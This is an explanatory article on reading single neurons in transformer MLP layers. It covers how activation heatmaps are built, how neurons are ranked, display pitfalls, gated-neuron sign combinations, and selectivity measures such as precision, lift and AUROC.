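# Reading single neurons in transformer MLP layers: activation heatmaps and the evidence for feature detectors

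## What is a neuron in a transformer's MLP layer, and why might it detect a feature?

An activation heatmap is a passage of text in which the colour behind each word shows how strongly a neuron, one small unit of a neural network, responds at that point. Researchers use heatmaps to guess what the neuron detects, such as quotation marks or talk of television programmes, but they still have to test the guess. The practice belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour by its internal computations. Most of that work now concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

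### From text to the residual stream

A fixed procedure splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector, which is a list of d numbers (d is in the thousands for most current models), and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, often called the feed-forward layer). Attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the MLP works on each token's vector separately.

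Neither part replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something and adds the result back. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write a layer as follows, leaving out a normalisation step:

h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

The running vector h is called the residual stream. At any depth, it equals the token's first vector plus everything the earlier parts of the model have added. After the last layer, the model compares the stream with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary and turns the resulting scores into probabilities for the next token.

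An MLP works only on the residual stream at one token, but attention has already added information about the preceding text to that stream. A neuron can therefore respond to "bank" in a passage about rivers and stay at zero on the same word in a passage about loans. A heatmap colours the token where the neuron responds, even though the cause may be many words earlier.

### The MLP, neuron by neuron

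In its plain form, and without the constant terms that some models add, the MLP computes

MLP(x) = W_out · act(W_in · x)

Here x is the residual stream at one token, and W_in and W_out are matrices of learned weights. W_in turns the d numbers of x into a longer list, typically of 4d numbers. The function act then changes each number separately, and W_out turns the list back into d numbers. The original transformer used ReLU for act, which keeps positive numbers and sets negative ones to zero. The later functions GELU and Swish are smooth approximations of ReLU.

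A neuron is one position in the MLP's longer, intermediate list of numbers, together with its input weights and its nonlinearity (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*). The number that the nonlinearity produces there is the neuron's activation. GPT-2 XL, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 307,200 neurons.

The matrix formula hides what any one of them does. Let w_in,i be row i of W_in, and w_out,i column i of W_out. The same calculation in a different order is then

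MLP(x) = Σ_i act(w_in,i · x) · w_out,i

with one term for each neuron. The neuron first takes the dot product of its input weights with x: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. For an x of given length, the result is largest when x points the same way as the weights. It is zero when the two are at right angles and negative when they point in opposite ways. The function act turns this reading into the activation, and the neuron adds its output vector to the stream in that proportion. So a neuron reads along one direction and writes along another. Both directions are fixed once training ends, and only the amount changes from token to token.

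Suppose the residual stream at one token is x = (1, 2, −1), and a neuron has input weights (2, 1, 1) and output vector (0, 1, −0.5). The dot product of x and the input weights is 2·1 + 1·2 + 1·(−1) = 3. ReLU leaves this unchanged, so the activation is 3, and the neuron adds 3 · (0, 1, −0.5) = (0, 3, −1.5) to the stream. If no other neuron were active, the stream after the layer would be (1, 5, −2.5). At another token, where x = (−1, 0, 1), the dot product is −1, so ReLU returns zero and the neuron adds nothing. A heatmap of the activations would colour the first token and leave the second blank, but it wouldn't show the output vector.

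Many recent models use a gated MLP instead. Llama and OLMo have one version of it and Gemma a close variant, as Gerstner and Schütze (2026), in *GLUScope*, note in presenting a tool for inspecting such neurons. The formula has a second input matrix:

MLP(x) = W_out · (Swish(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_in · x))

The sign ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry, and Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)), which is close to z for large positive z and close to zero for large negative z. Written as a sum over neurons, this becomes

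MLP(x) = Σ_i Swish(w_gate,i · x) · (w_in,i · x) · w_out,i

Each neuron now takes two readings of the stream, applies Swish to the gate reading, and multiplies the result by the other reading. Suppose the neuron from the example keeps (2, 1, 1) as its gate weights and gets new input weights (−1, 0, 1). On the first token the gate reading is 3, and Swish(3) is about 2.86. The other reading is −2. The activation is then about −5.72, and the neuron adds (0, −5.72, 2.86), which points opposite to its old output direction. A ReLU neuron can't do this because its activation is never negative. In a gated model, a strongly negative activation matters as much as a strongly positive one, and the possible combinations of signs in the two readings may need separate interpretations.

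### Why look at neurons rather than other directions

The activation space of a hidden layer with 4,096 neurons has infinitely many directions, and a property of the text could correspond to any of them. We therefore still need a reason to inspect neurons one at a time.

A neuron might detect a feature because the activation function, act, treats each neuron separately. If two neurons have readings (1, −1), ReLU turns these into (1, 0). Rotating the pair by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Applying ReLU along rotated axes therefore computes a different function, so the choice of axes is part of the network's computation. Interpretability researchers call a set of axes like the neurons' own a privileged basis.

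The MLP's output has no such axes. If we rotated every vector in the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that writes to it or reads from it to match, the model would make exactly the same predictions, normalisation aside. So there is no special reason to expect the seventeenth number of an MLP's output to mean anything, while there is at least some reason to expect the seventeenth neuron to.

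A privileged basis is one in which the architecture encourages features to line up with the axes, a definition that *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) takes from earlier work. The architecture doesn't guarantee this alignment, so its strength has to be measured. Arora and colleagues measured the effect in Llama 3.1 8B on sentences that need a verb to agree with its subject: "The athlete that the managers like" needs "does", while "The athletes that the managers like" needs "do". They kept the units that mattered most for the choice and held the rest at their average values. With neuron activations as the units, they needed roughly a hundredth as many as with the coordinates of the MLP's output. Earlier comparisons had used the output coordinates to represent the model's own units, which on this evidence made neurons look worse than they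 are. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the privileged basis explains the gap. This is plausible, though neuron activations and MLP outputs also differ in other ways, including width.

### What counts as a feature

Researchers hope to find neurons that detect features, but they disagree on what a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) collects several uses of the word: a direction in activation space, a node in a circuit, or an entry in the dictionary of a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations using a few active units out of a large set. Some of the confusion arises because "feature" sometimes refers to a thing inside the model and sometimes to a property of the input, as Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*. Philosophers call the first the vehicle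 of a representation and the second its content. Someone reading a neuron's heatmap is trying to infer the content, such as "inside a quotation", from the vehicle, which is the neuron.

Even with that cleared up, researchers disagree about which contents and vehicles should be called features. Some start from human concepts. Feldhus and Kopf define a concept as a description, in terms people can follow, of some regularity that the model has come to represent. On that view, a detector is a neuron whose activation follows something a person can name, and anyone can check the claim by comparing the heatmap's colours with the label. But a neuron that tracks a regularity people have no word for cannot count, however much the model depends on it. Barez and colleagues allow for concepts without any natural human description, but they too reserve "feature" for representations of concepts that people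 can interpret. They also require the feature to predict the concept and be causally relevant to it.

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction φ in activation space. The projection φ · h measures how strongly the concept is present in the activations h, and adding more of φ pushes the model's behaviour towards that concept. The hypothesis has a strong version, which covers all of a model's concepts, and a weak version, which covers only some. Barez and colleagues review counterexamples, such as representations spread over several interacting subspaces, and call the hypothesis a useful approximation. If features are directions in a layer's activations, a neuron detects a feature only when φ runs along that neuron's axis. If a model represents more features than it has neurons, most features cannot have an axis to themselves.

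A feature can also be a variable in a computation. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a framework that starts with a causal model of a task, whose variables stand for the concepts needed to solve it. The next step is to find which part of a hidden vector, perhaps after a rotation, plays the same role inside the network as one of these variables. For verb agreement, the variable might be whether the subject is singular or plural. A single neuron would hold that variable if, in a sentence about one parent, setting the neuron to the value it takes in a sentence about two parents were enough to switch the verb from "is" to "are". A neuron that is active on every plural noun but has no effect on any verb would fail this definition, though it would satisfy the first one, at least in the version without the causal requirement.

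It is useful to define a feature as a property of the input that the model both represents and uses. A feature detector is then a neuron whose activation selectively tracks one such property and whose output the model uses as a signal of that property. A heatmap alone can't establish that a neuron is a feature detector, because it shows only the neuron's activation and not how the model uses its output.

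A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing, and a polysemantic neuron responds to several apparently unrelated things. Definitions of these terms also differ on whether the neuron must affect the output as well as respond to the input. Barez and colleagues give the example of a monosemantic neuron whose activation is large and positive on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and which shifts the output towards or away from blue-related concepts when someone changes its value. For a neuron to be polysemantic, they require two distinct concepts with inputs that each produce a large activation, and changing those activations must affect the behaviour connected with both. Feldhus and Kopf describe polysemanticity by the inputs alone, as most people do in practice. A neuron that responds to legal prose and to recipes, but influences the output only in legal prose, is therefore polysemantic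 by their description but not by Barez and colleagues' definition. Under either definition, two groups of passages that look unrelated may share a property that the reader has missed.

### Where the idea came from

Activation heatmaps predate the transformer. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) studied networks that read text one character at a time and carry a memory forward. They trained some on *War and Peace* and others on the source code of the Linux kernel, then coloured each character by the value of a single memory cell, from red at −1 to blue at +1. One cell tracked line length by starting each line at a high value and declining until the line break. Others turned on inside quotation marks or comments, or grew stronger as code became more deeply indented. The quotation cell kept track over about 230 characters, although training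 could directly capture dependencies of at most 100 characters. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that such cells exist but not how common they are.

In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network of 4,096 units to predict the next byte of text in 82 million Amazon product reviews. When they fitted a classifier for positive and negative reviews on top of the network, one unit stood out. A simple threshold on that unit classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096. They also coloured six reviews by the unit's value, drawn from a set they had chosen for high contrast, and the colour changed with the mood of the passage. Finally, they fixed the unit at +1 or −1 while the network generated text, which made the reviews favourable or unfavourable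 respectively, though the negative ones contained some stray praise. The classification and colouring are evidence of what the unit responds to, while fixing its value gives evidence of what it does, which many neuron labels still lack today.

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, applied the approach to MLP neurons, which neither earlier study had covered, because MLP layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters and had received little attention. They interpreted the sum over neurons as a memory. A neuron's input weights are a key that matches some pattern in the text, and its output vector is the value that the layer retrieves when the key matches. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still writes the layer in this form.

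Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. It used ReLU and had 4,096 neurons per layer, or 65,536 in all. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total. For each neuron, they computed the activation at the end of every prefix of every sentence in the training text ("I", "I love", "I love dogs") and kept the 25 prefixes with the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least 3 of the 25, described them, and marked each as shallow, such as a shared last word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

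The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted at least one pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9. For example, one first-layer neuron's top prefixes ended in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron responded to passages about television programmes that had no wording in common. A test without human judges also supported this difference between layers. When Geva and colleagues deleted single tokens from the top 50 prefixes of 1,600 neurons, removing the last token changed the activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

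This was good evidence that strong activations are not random, but weaker evidence that neurons are feature detectors. A pattern needed to appear in only three of 25 prefixes to count, a single person annotated each neuron, and nobody examined the moderate activations that make up most of a neuron's activity. The average of 3.6 patterns per neuron also fits poorly with the idea that each neuron detects one feature, though some of those patterns may describe the same thing at two levels. For example, one sixth-layer neuron had prefixes that were about the military and ended in "base" or "bases".

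The evidence from neurons' outputs was weaker. Geva and colleagues compared each output vector with the model's vocabulary to find the next token it promoted most, then checked whether that token followed the neuron's top prefix. In layers 1 to 10 it almost never did. From layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected from a random token. The test is narrow, since a neuron can contribute to a prediction without promoting the exact next word most strongly. It also assumes that every layer uses the same coding as the final layer.

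A layer's output also combines the contributions of many neurons. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer were active at once. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token was not the top-ranked token of any single neuron in it.

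## How does an activation heatmap pick out candidate neurons?

Researchers still make activation heatmaps with Geva and colleagues' procedure, which keeps the passages that activate each neuron most, and they now apply it to models with several hundred thousand neurons. Some of the procedure's settings affect which neurons a researcher notices and what those neurons seem to detect.

### From a corpus to a coloured passage

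The procedure starts with a corpus. If a neuron responds to legal contracts and the corpus contains none, the heatmap will show whatever else weakly activates the neuron, and the reader can't tell from the colours that anything is missing. Written descriptions of neurons also depend on the corpus, as Feldhus and Kopf point out. They list three projects that described neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. The first took its passages from chat logs and web pages, the second from the Pile, a mixed collection that includes books and code, and the third from C4, a filtered crawl of the web. The three descriptions of a neuron can therefore differ because of the corpus as well as the method.

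The model then processes each text, and software records every neuron's activation at every token. The software must record these activations before the output matrix W_out combines them.

A model with 458,752 neurons produces about 1.8 trillion activations on only 4 million tokens, which would take up 3.7 terabytes at two bytes each. To avoid storing them all, the software keeps a running list for each neuron of the k passages with the highest peak activations, where k is usually between 10 and 50. Suppose k is 3 and the list holds passages with peaks of 4.1, 3.8 and 3.0. If the neuron peaks at 3.5 in a new document, that passage replaces the one with a peak of 3.0, while a peak of 2.9 would leave the list unchanged. Each entry needs only the activation, the document's number and the token's position, since the software can look up the text later.

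Most lists include each document only once. Without this rule, a single page that repeats a phrase forty times could fill the whole list, and the reader would mistake one author's habit for the neuron's general behaviour. The rule doesn't remove near-copies of a page, which are common in web text.

Ranking passages by their peak activation also makes some kinds of neuron easier to recognise than others. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 5 at one token of a 50-token passage and zero elsewhere, and an activation of 1 throughout a second passage of the same length. The first passage ranks higher by peak (5 against 1), but the second ranks higher by average (1 against 0.1). Averages therefore make it easier to recognise a neuron that responds to a topic across whole paragraphs, but nearly all public tools use peaks, which make it easier to recognise a neuron that responds to one word.

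Finally, the software colours each token according to the neuron's activation on it, and a researcher reads the passages and forms a hypothesis. Suppose the strongest colour falls on "bill" in "the Senate passed the bill", "he vetoed the bill" and "an amendment to the bill". The neuron might respond to the word "bill", to "bill" in the sense of a proposed law, to legislation in any wording, or to American politics. All four explanations fit these passages equally well. Sentences such as "the waiter brought the bill" and "the Senate passed the act" help distinguish them, so the researcher should run the model on sentences like these before settling on a label.

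Each token in a transformer can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so text to the right of a coloured token can't have caused the colour. If the tokeniser splits a name into three pieces, the colour may appear only on the last piece, because that is the first position where the whole name is available to the model.

### One neuron over many texts, many neurons over one prompt

Researchers use the word "heatmap" for two different pictures. The first shows one neuron over many passages, and it suggests what that neuron responds to. The second is a grid with the tokens of a single prompt down the side and a number of neurons along the top, and it suggests which neurons may matter for this prompt. Here is an invented grid for the words "The parents near the car", with numbers in place of colours:

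| Token | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Neuron D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| parents | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 |
| near | 0.0 | 2.6 | 0.2 | 4.9 |
| the | 0.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 | 5.1 |
| car | 0.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 | 4.9 |

Neuron B becomes active at "parents" and stays active. This pattern fits a neuron that tracks a plural subject until the verb, but it also fits one that responds to any mention of relatives, or to every token after the first. Neuron C's activation rises on both nouns. Neuron D has the highest values in the table, but they barely change, so they give almost no information about this sentence.

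A grid is useful for comparing prompts. Suppose the researcher changes the prompt to "The parent near the cars", and B stops activating while C's activation stays the same. That result is consistent with the plural-subject hypothesis and counts against the "relatives" hypothesis. But the grid only shows how B behaves on the prompts the researcher tried. B might respond just as strongly to recipes, and only the other picture, with B's top passages from a whole corpus, could reveal that. In practice, researchers alternate between the two, using a grid to find a promising neuron and its top passages to come up with a new prompt.

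Some tools are designed to start from the prompt. LM Debugger, which Gerstner and Schütze describe as a forerunner of their own tool, shows which neurons were most active for a given prediction. The user can then change those neurons' activations and see how the prediction responds.

A screen can fit perhaps fifty columns, one per neuron, but Llama-3-8B has 458,752 MLP neurons, so some rule has to select which ones to show before anyone sees the heatmap. With this many to choose from, a few will match almost any pattern by chance.

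### Rules for ranking neurons

The simplest rule ranks neurons by their highest activation anywhere in the corpus:

M_i = max_t a_i(t)

where a_i(t) is the activation of neuron i at token t. This needs no prior idea of what to look for. A second rule needs two sets of text, one with a concept and one without, and ranks neurons by the difference of their means:

D_i = mean of a_i on concept text − mean of a_i on control text

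Feldhus and Kopf list the same quantity among the measures for checking a description once somebody has written it.

Ranking by activation times gradient requires a piece of behaviour to explain, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is" after "The parents". Let m be the score of "are" minus the score of "is". The gradient ∂m/∂a_i is the rate at which m rises when a_i alone rises a little, and the product

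a_i · ∂m/∂a_i

estimates how much m would fall if the neuron's activation dropped to zero.

The next table applies all three rules to the invented neurons from the grid. The means come from sentences with plural subjects (the concept text) and singular subjects (the control text). The last three columns are for the token "parents".

| Neuron | Highest in corpus | Mean, plural | Mean, singular | Difference | Activation | Gradient | Activation × gradient |
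|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| B | 5.0 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| C | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| D | 6.0 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 5.0 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

Ranking by highest activation puts A first, although A has nothing to do with plurals and its 12.0 may come from an odd string in a web address. Difference of means puts B first, and activation times gradient puts C first by a wide margin. Average activation would put D first, because D is always on. *From Heads to Neurons* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, uses average activation and firing frequency as baselines for its own method.

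Neuron C's victory needs a closer look. C pushes the model towards "are", but it would do so after a singular noun as well, so it can't be how the model tells the two apart. Arora and colleagues have a version of the rule for this situation. They take a pair of inputs that differ only in the property of interest and replace the activation by its change between them:

(a_i(x) − a_i(x′)) · ∂m/∂a_i

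Suppose that C's activation is 1.4 on "The parent" and B's is 0.4. C's score is then (1.5 − 1.4) · 2.0 = 0.2, and B's is (3.0 − 0.4) · 0.1 = 0.26, so B ranks narrowly ahead. The version with zero estimates what would happen if the neuron's activation were zero, while the version with a matched pair estimates what would happen if the neuron behaved as it does in the other sentence. Matched pairs are hard to write for most interesting behaviour, and without them only the version with zero is available.

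Both are estimates, because a gradient describes only small changes and the neuron's activation may have to change a lot. Integrated gradients, a standard remedy, averages the gradient over several points between the two activations, and Arora and colleagues used ten. They got better results with RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations and needs one gradient calculation per input. About 200 neurons chosen this way reproduced Llama 3.1 8B's verb choices almost perfectly.

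Raw activations have another weakness when the aim is to compare neurons. Take a ReLU neuron, multiply its input weights by 10 and divide its output vector by 10:

ReLU(10 · w_in · x) · (w_out / 10) = ReLU(w_in · x) · w_out

This rescaling makes the neuron's activations ten times as large without changing what the model computes. It also works on the second reading of a gated neuron. A ranking by highest activation therefore depends partly on a scale that has no effect on the model. Multiplying the activation by the length of the output vector removes this problem. *NEAT* (2025), which presents a method for linking neurons to concepts, includes that product among its baselines. Multiplying the activation by its gradient also removes the problem, since the gradient shrinks by the same factor as the activation grows.

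Correcting the scale doesn't seem to help much on its own. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) compares eight scoring rules on a million prompts, using each rule to select neurons and group them into communities. With activation magnitude alone, the first 10,000 communities reached a coverage of 2.72%. Weighting the magnitude by the output vector's length raised this only to 2.74%. Gradients alone gave 6.31%, and activation times gradient gave 9.94%.

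Different ranking methods can disagree systematically. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), an audit of neuron-selection methods, found that gradient-based and magnitude-based rankings were negatively correlated in all three models it tested. On a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the rank correlation between integrated gradients and Wanda, a score built from the sizes of weights and activations, was −0.58. Gradient-based methods tended to rank neurons in early and middle layers higher, and magnitude-based methods those in late layers. A list of the most active neurons in the whole model may therefore consist largely of late-layer neurons, which is a good reason to rank neurons within each layer.

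Both comparisons concern neurons that matter to the model's output, so rules that include the output have an advantage, and I would not conclude from these results that activation is the wrong thing to look at. Someone who wants to know what a neuron responds to still needs its activations, and the difference of means is the natural rule when the concept is known in advance. Activation times gradient is better for finding the neurons behind a particular prediction. The highest activation is useful mainly for ranking passages for a single neuron, since they all share the same scale.

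### How display choices change the picture

After choosing the neurons and passages, the person drawing the heatmap has to decide what activation gets full colour. Suppose neuron X's highest activation in the corpus is 10 and neuron Y's is 0.5, and on one token their activations are 2 and 0.5. If each neuron is scaled to its own maximum, X gets 20% of full colour and Y gets 100%. On a shared scale from 0 to 10, X still gets 20%, but Y gets only 5% and is barely visible. Separate scales are better for seeing when each neuron responds. A shared scale is better for comparing the sizes of their activations, although those sizes are partly arbitrary, as noted above.

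Some displays instead scale the colors to the maximum activation in the passage shown. The darkest token in every passage then looks equally dark, whether its activation is 10 or 0.1, and a passage that barely activates the neuron looks like a strong example. Readers should check that a heatmap also gives the activation values.

Rounding can also hide weak responses. According to *Circuit Insights* (2025), the usual pipeline for automatic descriptions rescales activations to a fixed range, such as 0 to 10, and lists them beside the tokens. If a neuron's maximum activation is 20, an activation of 0.9 becomes 0.45, which a whole-number display would show as 0. Feldhus and Kopf also note the loss of precision.

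Feldhus and Kopf count a neuron as having fired when its activation is positive. This rule is sensible for ReLU, but for a gated neuron it leaves out every negative activation, however strong. A heatmap of a gated neuron needs a separate colour for each sign, or the negative activations will appear as blank text.

#### The first token

In many transformers, the residual stream has far larger values at the first position of the input than anywhere else, almost regardless of which token is there. A neuron may then have an activation of 40 at the first token and never exceed 4 afterwards. If the heatmap's colour scale is set by the maximum, every other token gets at most a tenth of full colour. The list of top passages also fills up with the openings of unrelated documents.

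Leaving the first position out of both the scale and the ranking fixes this. Some software puts a special marker in front of the text, so that the marker occupies the first position instead of a real word. Gerstner and Schütze put an end-of-sequence marker there. TransformerLens, a library for recording a model's internal activations, does this by default, but Hugging Face's library does not. Someone who copies a passage from a viewer into another program may therefore get different activations for the same words.

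#### Cut-off context

A heatmap has limited space, so most tools show only a window around the token with the highest activation. The labelling method *np_max-act-logits* on Neuronpedia, an open platform for exploring models, uses 24 tokens around that peak. This is enough for a neuron that responds to a phrase, but too short for one that depends on the wider text.

*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) describes a neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, OpenAI's smallest GPT-2 model, that distinguishes Commonwealth from American English using the surrounding text. If "colour" occurred sixty words before the peak activation, a 24-token window would leave it out, and the reader would be looking for a pattern in words that didn't cause the activation. A simple check is to feed the model only the text in the window. If the activation drops sharply, the cause was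 outside the window.

#### Which passages to show

The choice of passages has the largest effect. If a neuron has a positive activation on 10% of a corpus of 20 million tokens, it has 2 million positive activations, and a reader who looks at the top 16 sees fewer than one in 100,000 of them. The rest often do not resemble those 16.

One way to see more of a neuron's behavior is to sample passages at random from a longer list of its top activations. MaxAct*, which *Circuit Insights* uses as a baseline, stores the 1,000 highest activations and samples 15 passages from them uniformly. This makes a few unusual texts less likely to determine the label, but all the passages still come from the top of the neuron's activation range. Sampling from every part of that range, including the weakest activations, gives a much more representative picture of the neuron.

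### Public viewers

Most people who want to look at a neuron don't need to run the procedure themselves, because Neel Nanda's Neuroscope, from 2022, has a page for each neuron in a range of models with the passages that activate it most. Gerstner and Schütze took Neuroscope as their main inspiration, but they note that it offers little besides those passages and doesn't cover newer models.

In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a description of every neuron in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI released the descriptions and a neuron viewer. Besides the passages that activate each neuron most strongly, the data include random samples from several ranges of activation and one fully random sample, according to a copy of the project's documentation on Ecosyste.ms.

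Neuronpedia began as a game in which people competed to describe neurons, and it now covers many other parts of models. According to its *Introduction*, the collection has 8.6 million MLP neurons from 10 models, with explanations from community researchers.

### Two builds and their settings

The effect of the settings is easiest to see in two datasets for models with gated MLPs. The first, a public dataset from 2024, covers all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3-8B (14,336 in each of 32 layers). The second is the dataset behind GLUScope, Gerstner and Schütze's tool for OLMo-7B.

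| Setting | Llama-3-8B dataset | GLUScope |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | FineWeb-Edu, educational web pages | Dolma, a general training corpus |
| Text read by the model | 4 million segments of 128 tokens | 45,734 texts of up to 1,024 tokens, just over 20 million tokens in total |
| Positions that compete | the 96th token of each segment | every token, but only one place per text in each list |
| Examples per neuron | 32 | 16 for each combination of signs |
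| Text on display | 32 tokens before the peak and 31 after | everything up to two tokens after the peak |
| Computing time on one A100 chip | about 12 hours | about 5 days |

The Llama dataset's makers fed the model 512 million tokens but ranked each segment only by the activation at its 96th token. That left 4 million positions to rank, a fifth of GLUScope's number. A neuron that responds to one token in a million should have about 4 real hits among those positions. The other 28 places in its list would go to weaker activations that may be unrelated to those hits. GLUScope's 20 million tokens should contain about 20 hits, enough to fill a list of 16 if they come from different texts.

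Fixing the position also helped by keeping the odd behaviour of the first token out of the ranking, since every peak has at least 95 tokens before it. But a snippet shows only 32 of those tokens, and the model may have responded to something in the other two thirds.

How closely a corpus matches the model's training data affects how its heatmaps should be interpreted. Meta hasn't released Llama's training data, so the dataset uses FineWeb-Edu instead, which contains little of the chat, slang or code that Llama presumably learned from. OLMo's training data is public, and GLUScope's passages are a random sample of it.

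The Llama snippets show the same broad progression that Geva and colleagues found in their much smaller model. In the lower layers, the dataset's creators found neurons that respond to a single word or part of a word. Higher up, they describe a neuron in layer 15 that responds to the removal of something to relieve a bad situation, and one in layer 24 that responds to text about highly intelligent and successful people. These descriptions are impressions from top passages, so they are hypotheses, like those about "bill" above.

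For each neuron, that dataset keeps only the snippets with the highest activations. GLUScope sorts activations by the signs of the gate reading and what Gerstner and Schütze call the in reading, and keeps a separate list for each of the four sign combinations. It also reports how often each combination occurs and its average and extreme values.

### The "again" neuron

Gerstner and Schütze show why the separate lists matter with neuron 9634 in OLMo's final layer, which they found by examining its weights. Its output vector points in nearly the same direction as the vector the model uses to score "again" as the next token, so a positive activation makes "again" more likely. Both sets of input weights point in roughly the opposite direction. Because the two sets are so similar, they expected the gate and in readings to usually have the same sign, which would make the activation positive.

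The counts contradicted this. On 67.7% of tokens, the gate reading was positive and the in reading negative, so the activation was negative. In the strongest passages of this type, the next token was usually an adverb such as "meanwhile", "instead" or "later", which had no obvious connection with "again". A negative activation subtracts the "again" direction, so the neuron may be making "again" less likely where a different adverb belongs. That is a guess from the weights, and the passages alone can't confirm it.

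The examples showed no visible pattern when the gate and in readings were both positive. The strongest example was on "door", before "often", and the next strongest was on the end of "volcanoes", before "body". There was also no visible pattern when the gate reading was negative and the in reading was positive.

The readable pattern was in the remaining 17.34% of tokens, where both readings were negative and the activation was therefore positive. In the strongest of these cases, "again" was often the correct next word or a plausible one. Many of these tokens were "once", as in "once again". The pattern arises because the input weights point away from "again". Two negative readings therefore mean that the residual stream already points towards "again", and the neuron pushes it further in that direction.

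An ordinary list of the passages with the largest positive activations would have shown "door", "volcanoes" and similar words, and missed all of this, because the activations are small when both readings are negative. They never exceed 1.58, while the neuron reaches 3.48 when both readings are positive and −5.12 when only the in reading is negative. Swish never falls below about −0.28, so with a negative gate reading the activation can be at most about 0.28 times the size of the in reading. For the activation to reach 1.58, the in reading must have been −5.7 or lower. A pale colour on the heatmap can therefore stand for a very strong reading of the input.

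This example covers only one neuron, and Gerstner and Schütze knew from its weights which word to look for, which makes a pattern easier to find. They also don't report how often the neuron stayed near zero when "again" was a plausible next word.

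## How can a selective neuron be told from one that is merely active often?

Suppose a researcher wants a neuron that detects French, and has a corpus of 1,000,000 tokens, 10,000 of them French. Neuron A fires on 600,000 tokens, of which 9,000 are French and 591,000 are in other languages. Neuron B fires on 9,500 tokens, of which 7,600 are French. A heatmap of French text alone makes A look like the better detector, because it shows A firing on 90% of the French tokens and B on only 76%, but leaves out the tokens in other languages.

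A neuron fires on a token when its activation exceeds a stated threshold. Its firing rate is the share of all tokens on which it fires, which is 60% for neuron A and 0.95% for neuron B.

### Precision, recall and lift

Recall is the neuron's firing rate on tokens that have the property, and the French heatmap shows only this. Precision is the share of the neuron's firings that fall on tokens with the property. Lift is precision divided by the base rate, which is the share of all tokens that have the property (here 1%).

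| Measure | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 9,000 / 10,000 = 90% | 7,600 / 10,000 = 76% |
| Precision | 9,000 / 600,000 = 1.5% | 7,600 / 9,500 = 80% |
| Lift | 1.5% / 1% = 1.5 | 80% / 1% = 80 |

A token on which neuron A fires is 1.5 times as likely to be French as a random token, while a token on which neuron B fires is 80 times as likely.

Lift also equals recall divided by firing rate (for A, 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5). Recall can't exceed 1, so a neuron that fires on 60% of tokens has a lift of at most 1.67 for any property. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder feature that was labeled as mentions of climate change and its impacts, yet was active on over 96% of tokens. Its lift for climate change can't be more than 1.04, so a reader learns almost nothing about the text from seeing that the feature is active.

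All these numbers depend on the threshold. Suppose most of A's firings on other languages are weak, and raising the threshold from 0 to 2 leaves 12,000 firings, 8,400 of them French. A's precision is then 70% and its recall 84%, making it about as good a detector as B. Zero works as a threshold for ReLU neurons but not for gated ones, so researchers have to choose a rule for those. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats the positive and negative activations of each neuron as two separate units and keeps about the 50 strongest units in a layer at each token. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, this fixes the average firing rate at about 50 / 28,672, or 0.17%, whatever the text. A firing rate from this rule isn't comparable with one that counts every activation above zero.

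### A measure without a threshold

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a neuron's activation is higher on a random token with the property than on a random token without it, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 means the activation carries no information about whether a token has the property, and 1 means every token with the property ranks above every token without it. A value near 0 is as informative as one near 1, because it means the neuron's activation is usually lower on tokens with the property.

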